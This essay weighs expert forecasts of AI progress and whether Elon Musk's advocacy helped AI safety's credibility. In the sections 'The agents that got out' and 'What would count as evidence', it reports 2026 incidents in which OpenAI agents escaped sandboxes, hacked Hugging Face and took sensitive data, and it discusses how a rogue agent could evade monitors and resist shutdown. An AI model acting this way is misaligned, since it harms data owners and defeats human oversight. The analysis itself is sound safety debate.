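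LeCun expressed his doubt about Go two weeks before DeepMind unveiled AlphaGo on January 27, 2016. The program had already beaten Fan Hui, the European champion, five games to none in a closed-door match on October 5–9, 2015, according to Google Research's *AlphaGo*. Other top researchers shared LeCun's pessimism and had assumed that Go would take another decade. But LeCun ran one of the world's leading AI laboratories and still did not know about a rival's result from three months earlier. Experts who say that nobody is close to building something can speak only for the laboratories whose work they know about.

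After AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that March, LeCun called the idea that true AI needed no more big breakthroughs "completely, utterly, ridiculously wrong", Information Age reported in *DeepMind’s AlphaGo victory not true AI, says Facebook’s AI chief*. He was right about at least the next step, because today's language models use a design that Google researchers didn't publish until 2017.

In May 2026 LeCun told Axios that AI was "still not very good at reasoning", and Capacity summarized his view as being that human-level AI was not coming any time soon. In October he told reporters in Seoul that AI merely reproduces what people already know, except in mathematics and software development (the Korean outlet iNews24, 2026). The next month Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had worked on since 1859. LeCun's exception is a large one because AI research consists mostly of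 mathematics and software, so a system that is original in those two fields can help build its successor.

Ng's "hundreds of years" is harder to judge than people who quote it tend to assume. He was talking about AI turning evil, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis has no bearing on that. When the interviewer asked whether he expected sentient AI in 40 years, he said that human-level AI needed new ideas, and gave no date. He also said that computers would become creative some day, but that this "might be hundreds of years from now". If the proof counts as creative, computers reached that point in eleven years.

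Pesenti had a good case about the AI of 2020. That year Etzioni told Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, that his trophy was too large for his carry-on bag and asked what he should do. Alexa answered, "I don't know that one." But in the post that The Next Web reproduced, Pesenti also objected to the claim that AGI was "gonna be upon us very quickly", and AI's abilities in 2020 were a poor guide to how fast it would improve. Six years later, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems with nobody directing them.

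Etzioni's 25-year horizon still has 15 years to run. None of the 80 fellows he surveyed in March 2016 expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. His own examples have held up less well. In a talk that looked ahead to 2035, he said computers could not yet tackle writing a doctoral thesis or a newspaper article, because nobody knew how to formulate those problems (Xconomy's *Artificial Intelligence, Today and in 2035, Still Not Human-Level Smart*). Chatbots now write passable newspaper articles in seconds. In August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, Ng still listed the thesis among the things AI could not do. Etzioni was bolder about cars, predicting that by 2035 people in Seattle would drive only as a hobby, and he invited his audience to make fun of him if he was wrong.

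Musk has tended to err in the opposite direction, repeatedly forecasting that AI would outsmart any human the following year. He was more cautious in an earlier forecast, from 2022, that AGI would most likely arrive by 2029. Fortune (2022) published a reply arguing that he had misled the public about how far AI still had to go. His 2022 forecast could still prove right or wrong, but it looks much less foolish now than it did then.

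In 2016, Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell warned Etzioni about experts who rule out breakthroughs. They wrote that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting energy from atoms as "moonshine" on September 11, 1933, and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. LeCun can counter that AI researchers have a long history of expecting human-level machines far too early. Both mistakes are common enough that nobody should plan around a single date.

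### Etzioni's canaries

Etzioni did something in 2020 that few of the other critics tried. He listed the events that would change his mind. He called them canaries, after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas, in an article that *Response to Oren Etzioni* reprints in full with objections. There were four:

- AI that frames its own learning problems, instead of relying on people to choose the goal and prepare the data
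- cars that drive as well as people do
- AI doctors that can interview patients, weigh complications and consult colleagues
- an assistant like Alexa that can hold a substantive conversation on a rich topic.

He added that once a canary collapsed, there would be "ample time" to design off-switches and decide what AI must never do.

By the end of 2022, ChatGPT could hold the kind of conversation that Etzioni had named as a warning sign. His sign about learning problems seems to be starting to appear, since Zuckerberg reported in 2025 that Meta's systems had slowly begun to improve themselves. The signs for driving and medicine are harder to judge, because Etzioni asked for human-level performance in situations that nobody had anticipated.

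*Response to Oren Etzioni* argued that Etzioni's plan contradicted itself. He had chosen "canaries", or warning signs, that would show human-level AI was approaching, so he could not also promise plenty of time after they appeared. The paper compared this to refusing to fund disease control until a local outbreak has begun to spread. But it agreed with Etzioni that AI probably would not learn to frame its own problems within ten years, so even people who worried about AI were not expecting rapid progress.

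Etzioni was partly right about how much time there would be. Four years after ChatGPT, AI still falls short of Ng's definition of AGI. Whether four years was ample depends on how the laboratories used it, and in 2026 OpenAI still had trouble keeping its agents inside their test environments.

### How soon and how dangerous

Musk and his critics often conflated the question of when very capable AI would arrive with whether it would be dangerous. LeCun has said that human-level AI might be five to ten years away and that it will be safe. Bostrom, by contrast, thought the danger was serious, but wrote in *Superintelligence* that it was "no part of the argument" that a big breakthrough was near. In a survey described in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), the most-cited AI scientists strongly expected machines to match people in most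 professions sometime this century, but thought it very difficult to predict when.

The risk of catastrophe depends partly on how likely superintelligence is to arrive soon. Suppose someone thinks it has a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe if it does. The risk of catastrophe over those 20 years is then 1%. If AI starts proving famous theorems and this person raises their estimate of the chance of superintelligence to 50%, the risk becomes 5%, even though they have learned nothing about whether people could control such a machine.

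Fast progress therefore weakens Ng's and Etzioni's argument that the problem can wait. It does much less damage to LeCun's argument. If the chance of catastrophe from superintelligence is practically zero, as he believes, it stays that way whether the machine arrives in 2030 or 2130. The Riemann proof doesn't show whether he is right, because a safe AI and a dangerous one would both have produced it.

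### The agents that got out

The incidents of 2026 are more relevant to the question of danger. In July, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) hacked Hugging Face, the company that hosts open AI models. CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior* covers six reports that OpenAI released on September 16. According to Forlini (2026), in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, these were the first reports under a new disclosure framework, and one involved the removal of an "obligation to be subservient". Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, reported that the company was also setting up a process for reporting safety issues internally.

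OpenAI reported four more incidents in October, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical", but took months to discover or disclose them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

LeCun told Forlini that the incidents were "totally preventable". "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said. He said they should have been confined to sandboxes, isolated environments that keep software from doing harm outside them, but the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He thinks many AI laboratories do not understand cybersecurity. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, likewise held OpenAI's management responsible for the Hugging Face hack. An OpenAI safety researcher agreed with LeCun that the security was poor, but considered this one of the main reasons that AI might do "great harm to the world".

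LeCun is probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped much of this, and the incidents can be explained without a machine that hates people or wants power. The phrase about subservience is weak evidence of a motive, because language models learn from a lot of human writing about rebellious robots. But Musk's hedge fund and Russell's coffee robot examples were also about machines that do what someone asked. Geoffrey Hinton made the same point in September, saying that AI systems' main concern at present is to achieve whatever goal people give them, and that even with no bad actor involved, an AI might derive subgoals "that cause it to want to get rid of people" (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*). LeCun and Hinton describe the agents in nearly the same way but disagree about whether the people in charge will always contain them.

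LeCun's explanation weakens his own case on that question. Fortune (2023) reported that in June 2023 he said people "are not stupid enough" to give unlimited power to systems they had not thoroughly tested in sandboxes. He can reply that no one has given an agent unlimited power yet, and that engineers learn to build better sandboxes from leaks during testing. But his confidence depended on competent builders noticing and correcting their mistakes, and one of the richest laboratories in the world built bad sandboxes and took months to deal with some of the results.

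In Seoul he gave two more reasons for calm: with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jets, and AI improves gradually in many fields, so a superhuman system cannot suddenly appear and rule over people. As in 2019, the comparison with jets is weak because plane crashes do not threaten the survival of the human species. Gradual progress would help if people could see it, but AlphaGo was a secret for more than three months, and OpenAI's agents did things that OpenAI did not know about.

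### "It's not zero"

In August 2026 Lila Ibrahim, Google DeepMind's chief AI readiness officer, told Fortune that the odds of AI wiping out humanity were "not zero", and that anything beyond that would be a guess. She also disputed Musk's optimism. He had told The Economist that "money won't matter in 2036", because robots would make everything so cheap, and Ibrahim answered that nobody could predict what the future would look like. Royle's headline, which said she disagreed with Musk's predictions, makes it sound as if she was rejecting his warnings instead.

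Her answer on extinction is almost the same as the one Musk gave an AI safety summit in 2023, when he put the chance at "above zero". She also said it would "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk", nine years after Zuckerberg used the word "irresponsible" about people who did. Her statement is good evidence that the subject is respectable inside the laboratory that gave Musk the idea. It is weak evidence of the size of the risk, because Ng's estimate of one in ten million is also above zero.

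### What would count as evidence

Rodney Brooks implied in his 2018 debate with Sam Harris that fear of superintelligence was unscientific because nothing could prove it right or wrong. He had a point about human extinction itself, since no one would survive to confirm it, but the steps leading to it are easier to test.

If LeCun is right that leaky sandboxes were the whole problem in the 2026 incidents, such incidents should become rare once the laboratories fix the sandboxes, even as agents grow more capable. If agents keep finding ways out of well-built sandboxes, or hide what they are doing from the people who monitor them, he will need another explanation. Ng put the chance that other leading AI systems would fail to detect or stop a rogue one at less than 1 in 100. The months that OpenAI needed are a reason to raise that figure, but only modestly, because a data breach is far less conspicuous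 than an attempt to kill everyone.

Some of the people who fear extinction have named dates. Jacob Coxon wrote that AI company employees earnestly believe AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Marcus thinks people need not worry about that scenario, though he accepts that AI poses many real risks. If it hasn't happened by 2031, Coxon's colleagues will have been too pessimistic about the date, and they should also lower their estimate of the danger somewhat. Stronger evidence against them would be AI systems that plan better than people, have years of access to money and computers, and still let their owners correct them when resisting would help the systems reach their goals. Another would be a method of control that kept working through several large jumps in AI ability.

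Today's agents cannot supply that evidence, because people can still switch them off. For the same reason, the incidents give Musk's position only limited support. An agent that steals data has crossed a boundary its owners meant it to respect, but human hackers have stolen medical and financial records for decades without getting any closer to taking over the world. To endanger humanity, an agent would also have to keep running after its owners noticed, gather resources faster than they could cut them off, and defeat everyone who tried to stop it, including people using other AI systems.

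## Did Musk's advocacy help or hurt the credibility of AI safety?

Even if Musk's warnings about AI were correct, the way he gave them may have made people less willing to believe them. Whether it did depends partly on the audience. Researchers decide whether safety is a respectable subject to work on, funders decide whether to pay for it, officials can make rules, and the public can demand rules or lose interest. Musk's comparison of developing AI to summoning a demon made headlines, but it could also embarrass a computer scientist trying to get colleagues to take safety seriously.

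Musk's money, his wording and his name may also have had different effects. A grant can pay for good research whatever the donor says in public, and comparing AI to a demon would have annoyed researchers no matter who did it. The messenger effect is the change in how people receive a claim because of who makes it. To measure it, someone would have to show one group a warning under Musk's name and another group the same warning under a different name or none. There seems to be no such experiment, so the evidence about Musk is indirect, mostly grant records, interviews, headlines and polls.

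### What the $10 million paid for

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico and published an open letter supporting research to keep AI "robust and beneficial". The founders of DeepMind and leaders of AI research at Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed it. Musk then pledged $10 million. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," he said, adding that he agreed with them. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, wrote that this agreement among researchers moved Musk to give.

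The researchers added to Musk's credibility before he gave them any money. Three months after the demon remark, he could point to people who built AI and had signed a letter calling for more work on safety, although the letter was much milder than his own statements.

About 300 teams applied for grants, requesting about $100 million in total, according to *AI grant results* (Tegmark, 2015). Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was the institute's president. Reviewers invited roughly the strongest quarter to submit full proposals, and on July 1 the institute named 37 winners, about one in eight applicants. They would share about $7 million, or about 7% of the money requested.

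Musk supplied $6 million of that first round, spread evenly over three years. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization that has since changed its name to Coefficient Giving, added $1,186,000 because it thought good proposals would otherwise go unfunded. It regarded the program as the first to offer grants explicitly for mainstream academic work on AI safety. The winning projects covered a wide range:

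- Stuart Russell, Owain Evans and Paul Christiano each led work on how AI systems could learn what people value.
- Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University worked on AI that explains its decisions to people.
- Thomas Dietterich, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, studied how a system could recognize a situation that its designers had not anticipated.
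- Heather Roff studied how to keep AI-driven weapons under "meaningful human control".
- Michael Webb of Stanford studied how to keep AI's effects on the economy beneficial.
- Benja Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

Only Fallenstein's project was plainly about superintelligence. Musk's critics later accused him of distracting people from jobs and weapons. That criticism may apply to his speeches, but it doesn't fit his grants, which helped pay for research on both topics.

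A grant from the same round went to AI Impacts, whose surveys later showed that fear of catastrophe was not a fringe opinion among machine learning researchers. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that the $49,310 grant, with a smaller one from elsewhere, was enough to employ a part-time researcher until September 2016. Critics who distrust the surveys because of the group's funders could also object to Musk's money, though the sum was small and came through a review panel.

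Dario Amodei, whose fear of superintelligence Musk would mock in 2026, sat on that panel as an adviser to Open Philanthropy. He argued that 11 proposals should reach the second round. Ten did, and four of them won grants.

### Did the grants make the field respectable?

Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) tried to assess the projects' achievements a year and a half after they began. By the institute's count, the winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organized or taken part in 87 workshops. Open Philanthropy believed the program had prompted researchers in neighboring fields to consider safety work and had made such work look more legitimate, but it was uncertain how large these benefits were.

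Open Philanthropy thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow. Nine more looked promising and probably would not have happened without the program. Eight grants went to people in the effective altruism movement who might well have done similar work anyway. Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that researchers might call their existing work "safety" to get money, which would be bad for the research but would also suggest that the label had become valuable.

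The assessment is not an independent audit, because Open Philanthropy had put money into the program and the institute's staff reviewed the text before publication. But its frank doubts make it more believable than the praise from grant winners. Francesca Rossi, who headed another of the field's main scholarly organizations, had just won a grant when she called the program "much needed".

Many of the projects also had only about $60,000 a year, less than Open Philanthropy expected a single graduate student to cost. Some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds, possibly because the budgets were tight. Deep learning was underrepresented among the winners.

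The open letter may have helped the field as much as the grants did. An official at the US National Science Foundation contacted Russell partly because of the letter, and Russell persuaded the foundation to include similar language in one of its calls for research proposals. Open Philanthropy did not know whether Musk's program had contributed to that.

AI safety research would probably have found other funding eventually. Open Philanthropy, for its own reasons, named AI risk a priority in March 2015, two months after Musk's pledge. Musk most likely made a large, public and competitive round of grants happen sooner. That was valuable for a field with few academics, and it is the best evidence that he helped.

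### The complaints of 2016

Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute had also signed the January 2015 open letter. The next year he told Carmichael, in *Why the Artificial Intelligence Community Doesn't Like Elon Musk*, that Musk was "irresponsible, disingenuous" and that he had never heard anybody say anything good about Musk. But Musk did have some support in the field, since the heads of two of its scholarly organizations had just accepted grants from his program.

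Etzioni called malevolent AI a reasonable thing to think about over a period of 50 or 100 years or more. He admired Nick Bostrom's research center at Oxford, although he disagreed with many of Bostrom's conclusions. But he could not understand why Musk would invest heavily in AI and then use "literally religious imagery" to attack the field. He found the talk of demons especially irresponsible from someone who was building self-driving cars.

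Etzioni respected Bostrom but not Musk, though the two feared much the same thing. This comes close to judging a warning by who gives it, but Musk also used more lurid language than Bostrom and had a company to run, so Etzioni was reacting to more than who was speaking. In 2016, at least, his contempt for Musk did not extend to AI safety research.

By March 2018, the association between Musk and worry about superintelligence seems to have spread. At the Palm Springs conference, according to Metz, Etzioni dismissed those who worried about superintelligence as people on Musk's side. That association made it easier to forget the AI researchers who had raised the worry before Musk did.

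Bostrom gave Carmichael a more favorable view. He admired Musk more for donating money to useful research than for talking, and said this set him apart from most people who gave such warnings. Bostrom said someone had to identify the problem so that money and talent would go into it. He added, "Beyond that, though, I think the alarm is counterproductive." He saw no sense in alienating AI researchers, who would eventually have to put any safety techniques into practice. He also asked those researchers not to pretend that nothing could go wrong.

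When Oxford won a grant from the Musk-funded program, the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* quoted Bostrom praising Musk for having decided "to actually do something about it". Bostrom's view that more alarm would do harm deserves a hearing because, as a beneficiary, he had good reason to be polite about Musk.

Surveys by Katja Grace's team found that researchers' support for safety work grew between 2016 and 2023, while Musk kept warning about AI, most prominently in his 2017 speech to the governors. If Bostrom was right, support should have fallen. The growth rules out a general revolt against the subject, but Musk's warnings may still have done some harm. Support might have grown faster if he had said less, and no survey counts the students who avoided the field because it sounded silly.

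The Future of Life Institute also had trouble with frightening images of AI. It announced its grants the week a new *Terminator* film opened, and Tegmark said the real danger of the Terminator scenario was that it "distracts from the real issues posed by future AI". Musk, the grant program's main donor, had mentioned the Terminator when explaining why he had invested in DeepMind.

### The Luddite Award

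In January 2016 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, gave its annual Luddite Award to the people who had warned in 2015 that AI could doom humanity. ITIF (2016) singled out Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. The foundation's president, Robert Atkinson, said he considered neither man a Luddite and that it was hard to think of anyone who invested as much as Musk in advancing AI, including safety research. But when Musk talked about summoning the demon, Atkinson said, "it takes us two steps back."

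The award is poor evidence of what anyone outside the foundation thought. The foundation chose ten nominees, including the campaign against "killer robots" and the states that had banned red-light cameras, and invited the public to vote for the worst. The AI alarmists won with 27% of the vote. ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those “Luddite” Awards* called the award "dumb" and noted that a year earlier it had gone to state governments that stopped Tesla from selling cars directly to customers.

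Atkinson was also defending investment in AI, which he feared would fall if doomsday talk frightened the public and policymakers. Investors were evidently not frightened for long, since technology companies were investing billions in AI by 2026. If Musk's warnings had slowed investment, some people who share Musk's fear of AI would have considered that a success.

### Who made the worry respectable?

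By June 2018, Allan Dafoe, who directed a program on AI governance at Bostrom's institute, had told Metz that people could now discuss the risks of AI "without seeming like you are lost in science fiction". Dafoe did not credit Musk with this change. Metz gave Musk some credit under the heading "The Imperfect Messenger", writing that few people who warned about AI had Musk's standing in technology, and that few if any had spent as much time and money on the problem.

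Several other things happened in the same years, and more have happened since.

| Event | Date | Whom it probably affected most | Musk's part in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | 2014 | Funders, researchers and Musk himself | Recommended it on Twitter |
| Hawking and Bill Gates voice concern | By mid-2015 | Press and public | None known |
| AlphaGo beats professional Go players | 2015–16 | Researchers | Early investor in DeepMind |
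| Google staff protest a Pentagon AI contract; Congress questions Zuckerberg | 2018 | Officials and public | None |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | 2022 | Everyone | Co-founded OpenAI, left in 2018 |
| Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio warn of extinction | 2023 | Researchers, press and officials | None known |
| OpenAI's agents hack Hugging Face | 2026 | Public and officials | None |

Musk contributed to several of these events, so his influence is hard to separate from theirs. He drew attention to Bostrom's book, but the book had also helped persuade him. He co-founded OpenAI, which had a safety research group by 2018 but also added a competitor to the AI race that some of its staff feared.

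Demonstrations seem to have influenced researchers more than advocacy did. In Grace's surveys, forecasts of when machines would outperform people barely changed during six years of Musk's warnings, then moved much closer within a year of ChatGPT's release. The median estimate of the danger did not change, so neither Musk nor ChatGPT appears to have made the typical researcher more afraid.

Andrew Ng's reaction to Hinton and Bengio is the clearest sign that the warning's credibility depended on who gave it. Musk had been making roughly the same claim for nine years, but Ng did not promise to ask people how AI could cause extinction until scientists he respected had made it too. By his own account, it mattered to him who was worried. But this is only one person's reaction, and AI had also improved a great deal in those nine years.

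As a famous industrialist, Musk could get a warning about AI into the news much more easily than a professor could. *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen's 2018 study of eight months of AI reporting by six British news outlets, found that industry prompted most articles and supplied more of the sources than any other group. The coverage often amplified companies' self-interested claims about AI's value. Musk was unusual among industry sources because he was warning about AI, but in such coverage his warning could look like another self-interested claim.

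### What Musk's name did to the pause letter

The pause letter of March 2023 is the best-documented example of how people responded to a statement on AI that Musk had signed. The Future of Life Institute wrote the letter, which called for a pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. Bengio, Russell, Gary Marcus and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak also signed it. The list passed 1,000 names immediately and 50,000 within two months.

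Musk's name nevertheless became the label for the whole letter. Perrigo's (2023) headline, *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, mentioned no other signatory. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* and PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* also used his name to identify it. Four months later the BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, still called it "a letter, signed by Elon Musk" in a statement that Fortune (2023) quoted.

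Reporters had a reason beyond his fame to mention Musk, since readers could reasonably want to know who funded the institute. Hendrix (2023) introduced it as "funded and advised by Elon Musk", and PC Gamer reported that the Musk Foundation had given it about €3.5 million in 2021, making the foundation its largest listed donor. The 2015 donation had helped make safety research respectable, but it had also begun a relationship that critics could now use against the institute.

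Most of the objections to the letter, however, did not depend on Musk.

| Objection | Who made it | Would it stand without Musk? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can worsen serious risks without reaching human-level intelligence, and less dramatic risks lack "Hollywood-level attention" | Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research the letter cited | Yes | PC Gamer |
| The institute puts imagined apocalypses ahead of racist and sexist bias | Various critics | Yes, though his donations gave it an edge | Reuters |
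| A pause is unrealistic and helps bad actors | BCS | Yes | Fortune |
| Some signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and Xi Jinping | Press reports | Yes | PC Gamer |
| Musk wanted others to stop while he started his own laboratory | LeCun, in 2024 | No | HR Grapevine |

The fake signatures may have done the most avoidable damage, because the institute wanted to be a reliable guide to dangerous technology but had not checked who was signing its letter. Musk had nothing to do with that failure. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reported that some of the real signatories were already walking back their positions.

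### The signatories nobody interviewed

For a course at MIT, Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, asked early signatories why they had signed the letter. They emailed 143 people, heard back from 37 and spoke to 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalypse that parts of the letter described. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed even though he "disagreed with almost every line". He thought AI was too important to leave to the free market, and this was the first time that many technology leaders had said so in public.

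The signatories' reasons varied more than the headlines suggested. Some feared that chatbots would spread falsehoods or encourage unhealthy attachments, and others worried about lost jobs or about a few companies gaining too much power. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that "all of this is just bad engineering" and asked people to imagine running a railway on the motto of moving fast and breaking things. Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, said that a civil engineer with a new kind of bridge does not simply build it and let the public try it. Only a few, such as the software researcher James Koppel, worried mainly about existential risk.

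Musk supposedly distracts people from these present-day harms, yet experts who worried about them signed the same letter he did. The public heard little about this. Struckman and Kupiec found that the public was aware of only a few prominent signatories, such as Musk and Tegmark, and that most people took the others for general supporters of the letter. Musk's fame therefore made a varied group of experts look as if they were all following him and shared his one fear.

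The fame of the leading signatories also attracted support. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, then at Northeastern University, thought the letter asked for the wrong thing for the wrong reasons, but he signed because "given the main signatories" it could have an impact on the public. He did not say which signatories he meant. Struckman and Kupiec thought the experts gave the letter the credibility that made it famous.

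They emailed only people who had signed, so their sample can't show how many others Musk deterred from signing. The institute had also privately collected hundreds of experts' signatures weeks before publication, so those experts could not have seen the headlines when they signed.

Musk then made the letter easier to dismiss. In June 2023 he told a technology conference in Paris that he "didn't think anyone would actually agree to the pause" but had wanted to state his opinion for the record (Fortune, 2023). Many of the other signatories had been equally doubtful. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, told Struckman that he did not believe anybody who signed had expected a pause. Unlike Perilli, however, Musk was hiring engineers for a new AI laboratory within weeks of signing, so people could suspect him of wanting time to catch up. There is no proof that this was his motive,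 but the suspicion alone gave his opponents something to discuss besides the letter's argument.

### A distrusted messenger and a worried public

Verasight's *Americans have a negative view of Elon Musk* (2026) found that 47% of 2,000 adults surveyed in April 2026 had an unfavorable opinion of him and 34% a favorable one, though the question was about Musk in general. That August, a CNBC poll asked people aged 18 to 34 which of nine technology leaders they trusted to act responsibly on AI. TechSpot reported that 30% trusted Musk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft came first with 35%, while Sam Altman had 31% and Mark Zuckerberg 29%. Young Americans seem to distrust the whole group, and Musk's twelve years of warnings have not made him much more or less trusted than the others.

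Worry about AI danger has become very common. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of Americans were concerned about AI as a potential threat to human survival. A week later, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% thought AI was moving too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

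Musk's unpopularity evidently did not discredit the idea that AI could threaten humanity. It might have slowed the idea's spread, but a poll can't show how many people would worry if he had never spoken. Distrust of Musk can even add to the worry, because someone who thinks reckless billionaires control AI has another reason to fear it, even if they don't believe Musk.

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is the closest thing to an experiment on whether it matters who warns about AI. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen to a script. At the end of July, Engagious told groups of conservatives and liberals to worry about catastrophic AI risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who ran AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this argument fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

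In August, Engagious removed the three names and described how OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Risks that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible. The result suggests that an actual event persuades people better than famous names do. But Engagious changed the names, the evidence and other parts of the script at the same time, so nobody can tell how much the names had mattered. It also tested Musk's name only alongside those of two other men.

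The participants supported six specific AI policies whether or not they feared a catastrophe. To that extent, the case for safety rules did not depend on warnings from Musk or anyone else.

The content of the warning may have been a bigger handicap than Musk himself. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes a test of several messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The messages differed in subject but not in speaker, so a more popular person giving Musk's warning might also have had trouble. The finding is compatible with the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll, because people can be concerned about extinction without feeling moved to act. The test took place before the incidents of 2026.

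A simple experiment could test the effect of Musk's name alone. Researchers could randomly assign people to read the same paragraph about losing control of AI, credited to Musk, to Hinton or to nobody, and then ask how serious they think the danger is. With 1,000 people in each group, a difference of about 4 or 5 percentage points between two groups would be statistically significant. The experiment would measure only how Musk's name affects readers today, not how his advocacy affected AI safety in 2014, when he was more popular and far fewer people had heard of the subject.

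### Politics and the Royal Society

Musk has also been a partisan figure since 2024, when he became one of Donald Trump's largest donors. In 2025 he led the new administration's drive to cut the federal government. If his politics had affected how people saw AI safety, liberals should have become suspicious of it and conservatives more receptive.

There is little sign that Musk's politics have made concern about AI partisan. In the Engagious groups, liberals were the ones convinced by the warning from Musk, Altman and Amodei, though they may have been responding to Altman and Amodei rather than Musk. Ortutay and Sanders found concern about AI in both parties. Axios (2026) did report a growing partisan gap, but it was in opinions of AI companies. Democrats had become more skeptical of AI, and Republicans were much more likely than Democrats to trust most of the companies. OpenAI's reputation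 score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Musk's X, but it widened for Nvidia and Meta too, so Musk's politics can't be the whole explanation.

Musk's politics alienated Hinton, the most prominent scientist who shares his fear of AI. In March 2025 Hinton called for the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, to expel Musk, a fellow since 2018. Hinton objected to the damage he believed Musk was doing to scientific institutions in the United States. The two men still agreed that AI could cause human extinction.

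A decade earlier, a public break of this kind might have hurt the credibility of AI safety, because few other people as famous as Musk were speaking for it. By 2025 Hinton had a Nobel Prize and could warn about AI without Musk's help. People who took the danger seriously no longer had to defend Musk to defend their view. Those who wanted to dismiss the danger could still bring him up, but they also had to respond to Hinton's warnings.

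### Access to officials

Musk's prestige probably helped him most with politicians. Inverse reported that after he spoke to the governors in 2017, John Hickenlooper of Colorado told NPR that many of them had felt as if they were in the presence of Alexander Graham Bell or Thomas Edison. No AI researcher then could have expected such a reception. Musk's standing as a messenger worked in his favor, and it rested on his cars and rockets, since he had done no research on AI.

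Subbarao Kambhampati, who headed the field's main scholarly society, complained about Musk's "megaphone". He said the Obama administration's 2016 report on preparing for AI had not shared Musk's concern with superintelligence, and he agreed with the report. If he described it accurately, two years of warnings had not persuaded the federal officials who studied the subject most closely. The governors Musk addressed admired him and were an easier audience, but some of them still doubted that it made sense to regulate such a young technology. Musk could get officials to listen, as Governor Hickenlooper's awe shows, but that did not mean they would regulate AI.

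Musk has since gained access to much higher levels of power, with no clearer result. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's call to slow AI development. Trump, whom Musk had helped to elect, opposed a slowdown because he feared China would gain an advantage. Musk's endorsement was brief and did not fully test his influence. The public was closer to Musk's original warning than Trump was. In a poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders, about 80% of adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, while fewer than half thought the same about competing with China on AI.
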